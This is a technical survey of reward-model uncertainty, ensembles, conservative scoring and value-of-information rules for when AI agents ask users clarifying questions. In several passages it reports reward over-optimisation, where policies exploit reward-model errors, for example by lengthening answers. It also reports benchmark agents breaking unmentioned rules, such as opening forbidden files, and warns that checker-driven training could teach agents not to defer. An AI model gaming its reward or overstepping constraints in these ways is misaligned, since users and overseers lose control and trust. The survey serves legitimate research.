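The simplest way to approximate a belief is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for a single factual answer about who created Superman varied widely.

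However, raw disagreement between reward models' scores can be misleading. Suppose one model scores two responses 5 and 3, and another scores them 105 and 103. Both predict the same preference with the same confidence, yet the standard deviation of the first response's scores is about 71. The ETH researchers therefore add a training term that keeps scores near zero, which they say others often overlook. Some of the spread in the Superman scores could come from such harmless offsets, since those scores are for a single response rather than the difference between two.

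A cheaper alternative is a Bayesian last layer. The language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers *z*, called an embedding, and a final layer multiplies these by weights to produce the score. The method estimates a probability distribution for those weights only. It finds the most likely weights and fits a normal distribution around them, using the curvature of the likelihood at that point (the Laplace approximation). Cercola and colleagues apply this to a layer of about 512 parameters after ordinary training has finished. The standard deviation of a score is then

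*u* = √(*z*ᵀ H⁻¹ *z*),

where the matrix H adds up the differences between the embeddings in all the training comparisons. H grows in a given direction whenever people compare two responses that differ in that direction. If *z* were a single number, four times as many similar comparisons would roughly halve *u*.

*RewardUQ* compares this method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to imitate an ensemble. The researchers trained reward models on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, using language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on a separate benchmark. The Bayesian last layer scored best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on the smallest dataset. The language model's size and prior training mattered more than the choice of method. Both the last layer and the ensemble that needs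 less computation improved a lot when the language model had already learned to judge responses.

For the two models whose calibration the researchers examined closely, predicted preference rates differed from actual rates by less than 10 percentage points on average. A gap of that size can still change a decision, since the flight assistant changes the booking at a belief of 0.7 but not at 0.6. The error in the upper and lower bounds was under 1 point, but this measure counts only bounds that are too narrow, so a model that always answered "between 0 and 100 per cent" would have no error. The researchers also scored how often each model was both confident and right, a test that such a model would fail. They did not train any policies.

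A more basic difficulty is that these methods measure the uncertainty that comes from having too few comparisons, whereas the flight assistant is unsure because people differ. Suppose 10,000 people compare the two options and 70 per cent prefer the change. The fitted score difference is 0.85 with a standard error of only 0.02, so the members of an ensemble would agree almost perfectly. Yet an assistant that assumed its user preferred the change would still have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. A small spread between reward models is therefore a poor reason for not asking. Some reward models predict a variance as well as a mean to capture disagreement between people, which is closer to what an assistant needs when it starts work for a new user.

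### Lowering uncertain scores

Developers mostly use these uncertainty estimates to prevent over-optimisation, which happens when a policy exploits errors in its reward model. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will typically have a score about 2.5 points too high. Training a policy to get high scores therefore also favours responses whose scores are inflated by error. Hahami and colleagues trace the standard evidence to Gao and co-workers, who in 2023 trained policies against one reward model and used a stronger one as a substitute for human judgement. As training went on, the two models' scores diverged.

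Conservative scoring reduces this problem by lowering the score of any response about which the reward model is unsure. One version, lower-confidence-bound scoring, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Coste and colleagues tested two others in 2024, subtracting a multiple of the variance and taking the lowest score in an ensemble, and found that both reduced over-optimisation. Hahami and colleagues derive these last two rules, along with plain averaging, from one formula:

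r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

r̃ approaches the mean score as β grows, and the lowest score in the ensemble as β approaches zero. If the belief about the score is normal with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

The rules give different results when, for example, eight members of an ensemble score a response at 4 and two score it at −4. The mean is 2.4 and the minimum is −4. With β = 0.5, the exact formula gives −3.2. The normal approximation gives about −9, far below every member's score, because the scores are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, which contain too few scores to estimate anything beyond a mean and a variance.

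Banerjee and colleagues instead multiply the penalty for departing from the original model by the variance of the response's score, so the policy changes less where the reward models disagree. In a simulated choice between three options, the worst option had the noisiest score. A policy that ignored the noise did worse than choosing at random in 39 per cent of trials, compared with 0.15 per cent for a policy that took it into account.

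Banerjee and colleagues then trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each pairing of a language model and a source of rewards, they trained 80 policies with the variance and 80 without it. The policies that used the variance gave more consistent results. In one set of runs, another reward model rated the responses. In the rest, the rating was the midpoint of score ranges that they had obtained by prompting a language model. No people judged the responses in either case. They acknowledge that the ordinary policy may earn more reward when the reward scores are accurate.

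The general formula is Hansen and Sargent's risk-sensitive rule with −2/β in place of σ. With β = 10 and a belief of 0.7 that the user wants the change, it makes the flight assistant leave the booking alone, which is worth 0, although asking once is worth 3.9 after the penalty. The assistant disappoints the 70 per cent of users who wanted the change, and like other risk-averse agents, it has no reason to ask whether the user wants it.

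Conservative scoring is still useful because a policy will exploit errors in the assistant's belief, which the flight calculation assumes is correct. Conservative scoring protects against a bad reward model but does little to help an assistant learn what its user wants. During training, some researchers instead raise uncertain scores, as in bandit algorithms, so that the system collects comparisons about unfamiliar responses.

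### When every member makes the same mistake

An ensemble detects only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 2 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging ten members reduces the independent part to about 0.16, but the shared part stays the same however many members are added, even a hundred. The average is therefore typically off by about 2, while the uncertainty estimated from the spread of the members' scores is only about 0.5.

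Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same judgements. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, every member will learn to reward length. A conservative policy can then make its answers ever longer without any penalty, because the members' scores rise together. The members of low-compute ensembles also share most of a language model, as do the reward functions sampled from a Bayesian last layer. If two responses have the same embedding, they get the same score and the same uncertainty, however much the difference between them matters to the user.

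Hahami and colleagues report that Eisenstein and colleagues found shared failures of this kind in 2024. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, and taking the lowest score could work worse than taking the average when an ensemble was small or its members were too alike. The theorem Banerjee and colleagues prove for their method assumes independent errors, so it doesn't cover shared failures.

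A shared error, like a misspecified model, can also make an assistant stop asking questions too early.

### Choosing what to ask during training

In active preference learning, the system chooses which comparisons people make. It usually picks the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward parameters. Cercola and colleagues use their Bayesian last layer to choose comparisons for RLHF.

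In the airline-meal example, this rule can favour the wrong question. If the user is equally likely to prefer chicken or pasta, a perfectly reliable answer about the meal provides 1 bit of information, while the question about the earlier flight provides only 0.24 bits at a belief of 0.7. But if both flights serve the same meal, only the question about the flight is worth asking.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, choose questions by their effect on behaviour instead:

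1. Draw pairs of reward functions from the current belief.
2. Measure how similar each pair is in practice, for example by whether the two functions rank the same options in the same order.
3. For each possible answer to a question, give more weight to the pairs in which both functions predict that answer.
4. Ask the question that leaves the most similar reward functions, averaged over its answers.

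Here the system treats two reward functions that differ only about meals as identical, so it doesn't ask questions to tell them apart. In a synthetic task, a simulated assistive-robot task and a language task, the method did up to 85 per cent better than information gain at learning rewards that carried over to new settings. It plans only one question ahead, because Ellis and colleagues regard planning a series of questions as intractable. It also compares questions without accounting for the burden of asking them, so it provides no rule for when to stop.

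A confident but wrong belief can waste questions too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied robots that first learn from demonstrations and then ask people to compare movements. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may focus on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from other people. The robot then learns a misleading weight for distance from people, which standard active learning has to correct before it can make progress.

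Their method uses the demonstrations and a language model to sort the task's features into three groups. It keeps the belief about features the person taught well, erases the belief about neglected features, and pushes the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the questions with the highest information gain are about them. In simulations of two tasks, the method achieved 13.0 per cent more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions.

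The researchers also tested whether it helps to tell people what the robot is unsure about. Twelve participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions: with or without the corrected belief, and with or without an explanation. Each change improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the participants were expressing objectives the researchers had given them, and the robot knew for certain which features the demonstrations had neglected.

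In the simulations, explanations sometimes became harmful as the questions went on. If a person considers only the distance from other people, a robot cannot learn from their answers how to weigh that distance against a spilled drink. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. A robot that assumes people consider everything, or only one thing, has the wrong model of their answers, even if every answer is honest.

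### Asking during a task

All of these questions are asked before the system starts work, and the answers shape a reward that it later uses without asking more. During a task, the system can ask only when it needs to, about the decision it currently faces. It also has to weigh the benefit of an answer against the interruption while the situation keeps changing.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built such a system for a simulated car. In training, it learned to drive for many sets of preferences about speed, lane and following distance. When driving for a user, it keeps a belief about which set the user has and asks them to choose between two actions, such as slowing down or overtaking, whenever the expected value of the answer exceeds a threshold.

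The study compared this car with two others, one that asked when it was most uncertain and one that asked at random. The 22 participants answered questions from each car over five drives.

| Car | Questions asked | Immediate repeats | Gap from preferred speed | "Asked at the important points" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 8.2 | 0.0 | 7.9% | 5.3 |
| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.0 |
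| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.2 |

Most of the uncertainty-based car's questions repeated the previous one. An answer may leave this car about as uncertain as before, and because it considers only uncertainty, it will then ask again. The first car asks only if it expects the answer to improve its driving.

Myers and colleagues describe two errors in their calculation that may partly cancel out. Like the one-step planner, the car plans as if it will never ask another question, so it can undervalue the first one. It also averages the values of plans that are each made as if the user's preferences were known, which overvalues the future. If the flight assistant averaged in this way, it would value waiting at 0.7 × 10 = 7 even if no new information could arrive, and would wait until the booking was about to close.

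(Their printed formula makes the second error everywhere, which would give every question a value of exactly zero. The average value with known preferences is 7 before the flight question and also 7 after it. The description in words, which compares the car's actual choices before and after an answer, avoids this.)

The researchers also set the threshold without measuring how disruptive a question is, adjusting it until the car asked about as often as they wanted. They assumed that answers arrive instantly, which would be dangerous on a real road. For their language-model assistant, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues form the belief by having a model write possible intentions in words and weight them by how well they fit the conversation.

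### Planning ahead with very many goals

*AssistanceZero* describes the largest attempt so far to plan many steps ahead under uncertainty about a person's goal. In a version of the game Minecraft, a human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human can see the plan for the house. The assistant has more than 20,000 possible actions, most of which place or break a particular block. Both players get +1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

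The researchers first tried PPO, which many developers also use in RLHF. Most of the assistant's changes early in training were wrong, so it learned mainly from its rewards to stop building, and ended up doing almost nothing. It neither waited for information nor used the information it got, so its inaction was not proper caution under uncertainty, though it might look like it.

Their own algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A single network looks at the history of the game and makes four predictions: a good action for the assistant, the total reward still to come, the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house, and the human's next action. The assistant then searches ahead much as Guez and colleagues' planner does, but with the network's predictions:

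1. Choose a promising or rarely tried action for the assistant.
2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Add both actions to the history, and let the network revise its prediction of the house.
4. Average the reward over that revised prediction, and continue from the new history.

Step 3 makes this an approximate Bayes-adaptive planner, because each imagined human action updates the belief in that branch of the search, as Bayes' rule would in an exact calculation. Over many training games, the network learns to make the same choices as the search.

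The table gives results for 1,000 simulated games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best of several variants | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Trained with search | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| The same, without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

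The last row matters for language models, which often have to reply quickly. The assistant did just as well without searching during the test, so the network had already gained the benefits of planning during training. The assistant did need memory, though, because it had nowhere else to keep a belief. In a separate test, the researchers removed the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next, and the assistant's contribution fell from 25.2 per cent of the house to slightly below zero.

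The researchers recorded five people over 18 games and compared eight models of human play. Models that assumed people act almost optimally predicted their play badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning.

The researchers then compared the search-trained assistant with two that learned by imitation. One imitated simulated builders, much as a code-completion tool imitates programmers, and the other had extra training on recordings of an expert human assistant. The imitators built 2.3 and 2.9 per cent of the house, and the search-trained assistant built 26.0 per cent. But the second imitator had little to learn from, because only nine games with the expert were available. The researchers did not run full RLHF, because it would require people to judge single moves, such as a step to the left,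 out of context. The experiment therefore shows that planning under goal uncertainty can work at this scale, but not that it beats RLHF.

Sixteen people also built houses with the assistants. For helpfulness, they rated the search-trained assistant 3.1 out of 5, the imitator with expert training 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the search-trained assistant than when building alone. Several were impressed by how this assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

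This assistant can't ask questions or propose actions for approval. It learns by watching and by making mistakes, which either player can fix. A wrong block loses 1 point and removing it earns the point back, so a corrected mistake loses only time. These conditions suit acting first and learning from the reaction, as with the separate tickets in the flight example. Nothing in a Minecraft house is irreversible like the joint ticket, so the experiment doesn't test whether the assistant would avoid a change that nobody could undo.

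The researchers outline how to apply the method to language models. Messages would replace moves, a written task description would be the hidden θ, one language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask about an unclear request, because the judge would know what the user had wanted from the start. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* takes a step in this direction by training assistants to ask questions within the amount of effort a user chooses to spend.

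## What language-model agents do when instructions are incomplete

Most language-model agents can ask their user questions at any point in a task, but they have no explicit belief over θ, no stated penalty for interrupting and no stopping rule. Some studies measure when and how often these agents ask without being told to. Others add a stopping rule and test whether the agents improve. The two kinds of study measure different things, because an agent that asks badly by default might still do well with a good rule.

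### When an answer still helps

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much clarification helps at different points in a task. They took 84 task variants from three benchmarks, each with part of the instructions missing, and ran them more than 6,000 times with four models. A message from the user supplied the missing part, since the agents could not ask questions, after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions the agent usually needed with complete instructions.

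The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, SWE-Bench Pro has code repairs, and TheAgentCompany has office work in a simulated firm.

| Benchmark and missing part | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
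| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10 per cent of the way through the task had a success rate of 0.78, compared with 0.40 for agents that never learned it. Most of that benefit was gone if they learned it at 30 per cent. According to the paper, missing inputs, such as which data source to use, are worth supplying until about halfway through. But on MCP-Atlas the gain from supplying them had already fallen from 0.13 to 0.03 by 30 per cent.

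Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how far the agent has committed itself. If C(t) is the share of its actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing information, then

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t)),

where VOI(0) is the value of the information at the start. The bound assumes that the agent cannot undo its actions. A flight assistant that has already booked a hotel and a taxi around the wrong arrival time gains less from learning the right one. A goal affects almost every step, so C(t) rises quickly, while a missing input affects only the steps that use it.

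On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at the 90 per cent point still succeeded in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent without it. The abstract's conclusion that information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no information is therefore too strong. Perhaps agents can rewrite code more easily than they can reverse other actions. However, some of the repairs needed only one action, so in those cases all five messages arrived at the same moment. The steep decline on MCP-Atlas is based on only 18 task-model pairs.

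### How often agents ask

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues gave three models tasks from TheAgentCompany, in 100 sessions each, and let them ask questions whenever they liked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through the task and Claude halfway through. The best time to ask about a goal on MCP-Atlas was much earlier, but learning the goal partway through never helped on TheAgentCompany's tasks, so these sessions don't show that asking earlier would have been better. Claude asked less than GPT-5.2 but succeeded more often, in 11 per cent of sessions compared with 3 per cent.

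Newer models have since replaced all three. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. A language model played 44 different users, put each task into that user's own words and answered the agent's questions.

The nine models asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, fewer than one for every five runs. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a run could contain several questions and every instruction in the earlier sessions was incomplete. Only 24 per cent of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Asking more would probably have helped only a little. In 1,230 runs, an agent scored lower on the user's version of a task than on the original instruction. In 59.9 per cent of those runs, the agent worked on what the user had mentioned but got something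 wrong. Only 17.1 per cent lost points solely because the user had never mentioned a requirement. When the researchers made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, the share of requirements it met on users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421. Giving it a profile of the user did not clearly help either.

In another 11.2 per cent of the lower-scoring runs, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent stopped as requested, but the automatic checker marked the task as unfinished. Training agents to satisfy that checker would teach them not to defer.

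Agents seldom ask about rules that nobody has mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks. Each task had one version with complete instructions and six versions with different kinds of gap. Every model ran in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its actions, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents finished 77.0 per cent of tasks when the instructions were complete and 13.8 per cent when the goal was missing. When the instructions left out a constraint, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents finished 77.5 per cent, but every finished run broke a rule.

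Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. The researchers estimated the benefit of an answer by assigning the average result for the same task with complete instructions to each run in which the agent asked a question. Their estimates imply that agents asked in at least 24 per cent of runs with a missing goal, but in no more than about 10 per cent of runs with a missing constraint. An agent can hardly overlook a missing goal, but nothing in the instructions indicates that a constraint is missing. The second case resembles the misspecified models discussed earlier, in which an agent does not ask because it has not considered the possibility that matters. An agent whose prior allowed for unmentioned constraints might ask before opening a private file.

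When instructions were incomplete, how often agents asked a question depended more on the harness than on the model. With the same models and tasks, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. The value of an answer is unlikely to vary that much between harnesses, so much of the difference probably comes from how each one prompts the model and handles its messages.

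### Adding an explicit stopping rule

The simplest remedy is to tell an agent to ask more, but this wastes many questions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn requests into database queries and often stopped asking while the request was still ambiguous. When the researchers told an agent to ask two questions, most of the questions addressed a real ambiguity. When they told it to ask ten, an average of 4.8 questions addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 were about unimportant details and 1.8 were ones the user could not answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) also found that prompting was not enough, because the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful.

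*Value of Information* instead has the agent calculate whether a question is worth asking. Before each question, the agent goes through these steps:

1. State a belief. The language model gives a probability for each thing the user might want.
2. Propose questions. It considers a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no.
3. Simulate the answers. For each thing the user might want, the model predicts how such a user would reply. Weighting these predictions by the belief gives the probability of each answer.
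4. Revise the belief. The model reads the conversation again with each imagined answer added, and states new probabilities.
5. Calculate the net value. From these probabilities, the agent works out the value of information and subtracts the penalty for asking.
6. Ask or stop. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

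This is the one-step rule from the flight example, and it depends on the probabilities the model outputs. In step 4, the model estimates its new belief without applying Bayes' rule, so its possible new beliefs may not average to its current one.

Suppose the flight assistant states a belief of 0.7 and correctly expects a yes with probability 0.62. It then says that a yes would raise its belief to 0.95 and a no would lower it to 0.5. Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average 0.78, so the assistant expects asking to make it more confident. It values the question at 0.62 × 8.5 − 1 = 4.27, when the correct figure is 3.4. If the penalty for asking were 4, it would interrupt the user when it should not. A developer could detect this error by checking whether the weighted average equals the original belief, which does not require knowing what any user wants.

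The researchers tested the method with two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending a flight and shopping online. One score combines ten animal games, worth 1 each, with one diagnosis worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 using the method, compared with 11.49 for the best rule that stopped asking at a fixed level of confidence. An agent that always asked 20 questions in each animal game and ten in the diagnosis scored slightly higher than the method, at 14.40. When the penalty rose to 0.05, that agent's score fell to 6.00, while the method scored 9.07.

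On flight recommendations with the lower penalty, the method scored 0.35 and asked an average of 1.49 questions. The best fixed schedules scored 0.32 and used three or four questions. The paper reports that, across different penalties, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition and had not tuned the method.

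The method did worse when questions carried a higher penalty. In a set of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 1.38 with a penalty of 0.10, compared with 2.28 for the best confidence rule. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the 0 of an agent that asked nothing. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation for the negative score is that the model overestimated what it would learn by asking. Looking only one step ahead cannot explain it, because a one-step planner with correct probabilities would ask only when it expected to gain, and so would on average do at least as well as an agent that never asked. The paper reports that the model's stated probabilities were fairly accurate for animals and less so for illnesses.

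### Learning when to stop

Training can teach a model when to stop asking questions, without an explicit calculation. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained a small language model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions. They labelled a conversation "stop" if the latest answer sharply raised a separate model's chance of making the right diagnosis. They then made a "continue" version by replacing only the last question and answer with less useful ones, so that the chance of a correct diagnosis fell below 30 per cent. The two conversations are equally long and almost identical, so the model has to learn what the last answer contributed. The small model also learned to give a reason for each decision, using reasons written by another language model.

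For comparison, they trained the same model on ordinary examples of stopping and continuing. In three conversations examined closely, this model became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said, whereas the model trained on pairs became much more likely to stop just after an informative answer. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, the full method still did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions, but the ordinarily trained model did worse.

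The labels depend on the chance of a correct diagnosis, not on how serious a mistake would be or how much the patient dislikes questions. The trained model therefore has one built-in trade-off, and a developer who wanted a different one would probably have to retrain it.

Li, Wu and Meng reward a model for each question according to how much the reply raises the probability of the correct answer. They also reward or penalise the decision to ask, depending on whether people had labelled the request ambiguous. Such labels can teach a model to recognise vague wording, but an agent also needs to know whether the ambiguity matters. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked about 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of all cases, vague and clear. A high rate of asking is weak evidence of good judgement, because other methods with similar rates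 differed considerably in accuracy.

### When the stated probability is wrong

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) shows how errors in an agent's belief affect a stopping rule. A small model works on an answer and can hand the task to a larger, more expensive one. The uncertainty is about the small model's competence, not human preferences. A larger model may be better at programming but may still lack information about whether a user likes early flights.

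As it works, the small model estimates the probability B that its own answer will be correct. Suppose the larger model succeeds with probability *q*, handing over carries a penalty γ, a wrong answer loses L and each remaining step costs κ. If the only alternative is to finish alone, the small model should hand over at step *t* of T when B is below

*q* − γ/L + (T − *t*)κ/L.

With *q* = 0.9, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, the threshold at the last step is 0.75. A full planner would also account for the option of handing over later.

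If the model uses an estimate B̂ in place of the correct B, its expected excess cost at this threshold is at most

L · E|B − B̂|.

An error matters only if B and B̂ fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The distance from B to the threshold is then no larger than the error. The loss from choosing wrongly is L times that distance, so it is at most L times the error.

The same argument applies to preferences. For the flight assistant, changing the booking is worth 30*p* − 20 more on average than leaving it alone, so 30 replaces L. If the correct belief is 0.6 and the assistant uses 0.7, it changes the booking and loses 2 on average, which is within the bound of 30 × 0.1 = 3.

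Shaikh concludes that developers should improve the estimate before they refine the rule. In a simulation, a growing share of failing answers looked exactly like successful ones. When that share reached 30 per cent, accuracy had fallen from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. The small model needed more help by then, but it handed over only 37 per cent of tasks, down from 47 per cent.

As with reward models, an assistant's probabilities need to be more than right on average. If 70 per cent of users want the earlier flight, an assistant that gives a probability of 70 per cent for every user is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about any of them. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, because it also penalises estimates that ignore useful evidence.

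A test on 257 programming tasks used two language models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 62.3 per cent alone. When it could hand over to the larger model partway through an answer, the pair solved 74.7 per cent and produced about as much text as the smaller model alone. Waiting until each answer was complete before deciding whether to hand over required 1.41 times as much text for about the same accuracy. This comparison counts words from the two models equally. The test also used a single fixed threshold for handing over, so it did not measure the benefit of planning ahead.

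### Telling planning from habit

An agent that asks about a vague request may have compared the likely results of asking and acting, or it may have learned that people like to be asked when a request is vague. Both can produce the same behaviour, but a tester can tell them apart by changing how much an answer is worth while keeping the request equally vague.

The table shows what the flight assistant should do after four such changes. The assistant starts with a belief of 0.7, a penalty of 0.5 per question and a user who answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. The last row uses the two-trip example, in which the assistant cannot ask but a form will show what the user wants.

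| Change | Bayes-adaptive assistant | Assistant with a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty rises from 0.5 to 4 | Stops asking and changes the booking | Asks as before |
| The payoffs shrink from +10 and −20 to +1 and −2 | Stops asking and changes the booking | Asks as before |
| The user starts answering at random, and the assistant knows it | Stops asking and changes the booking | Asks as before |
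| A joint ticket replaces two separate ones | Waits for the form before changing the first flight | Makes the same choice with either ticket |

*Value of Information* varied the penalty for asking questions. When it rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 8.48 to 4.20 questions per animal game, but only from 7.63 to 6.99 per diagnosis. The smaller drop for diagnosis is expected, since a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, going from 11.80 to 11.46 questions per animal game and from 8.07 to 7.99 per diagnosis. These agents use a formula that includes the penalty, so the results show how well the calculation works, not whether a language model would respond to a penalty by itself. The comparison of stakes is also imperfect because the agent had 100 animals to choose from but only 15 illnesses.

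In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) prove that, if all mistakes are equally bad, a question is worthwhile when the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answer is lower than the error rate without asking. But their agent asks whenever its uncertainty about how to update its record of the user's preferences passes a fixed threshold, which they set to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. If the penalty for asking rose, the agent would ask as often as before.

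The clearest test of how an adviser's reliability affects asking used agents that plan over beliefs, not language models. Asmar and Kochenderfer varied the quality of the adviser in their chasing task over five levels, from random to nearly perfect. The agent that learned about its adviser asked 0.33, 5.29, 4.53, 3.22 and 3.01 times per chase, from the worst adviser to the best. It soon stopped asking a random adviser, asked a mediocre one repeatedly because each answer revealed little, and needed fewer answers from a good one. A habit of asking about vague requests would not produce this rise and fall. The flight assistant should show the same pattern, asking no questions of a user who answers at random, 2.94 on average of one who is right 80 per cent of the time, and exactly one of a user who is always right.

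Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested an agent that expected its adviser's quality to change over time. It usually adapted sooner when the quality did change. But it asked a permanently random adviser 5.75 times per chase, because it kept allowing that the adviser might have improved.

None of these experiments varied reversibility alone. Gulati and colleagues varied how much work an agent had done before the information arrived, but not whether it could undo that work. A test with the two kinds of ticket would also need a control in which no form is coming and the assistant cannot ask, because a model may have learned to hesitate at words such as "permanent" or "non-refundable". In that control, a Bayes-adaptive assistant with a belief of 0.7 would learn nothing by waiting, so it changes the joint ticket at once. If an assistant still holds back there, it is responding to the wording.

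Passing such tests would not prove that a model runs through possible futures while it works, because training can build the results of planning into a network, as it did for the Minecraft assistant in *AssistanceZero*. It matters more to the user whether the behaviour persists in situations unlike those in training. One way to check this is to multiply both the payoffs and the penalty for asking by ten. A Bayes-adaptive assistant should ask just as often as before, while an assistant that has learned to ask whenever the stakes sound high would ask more.
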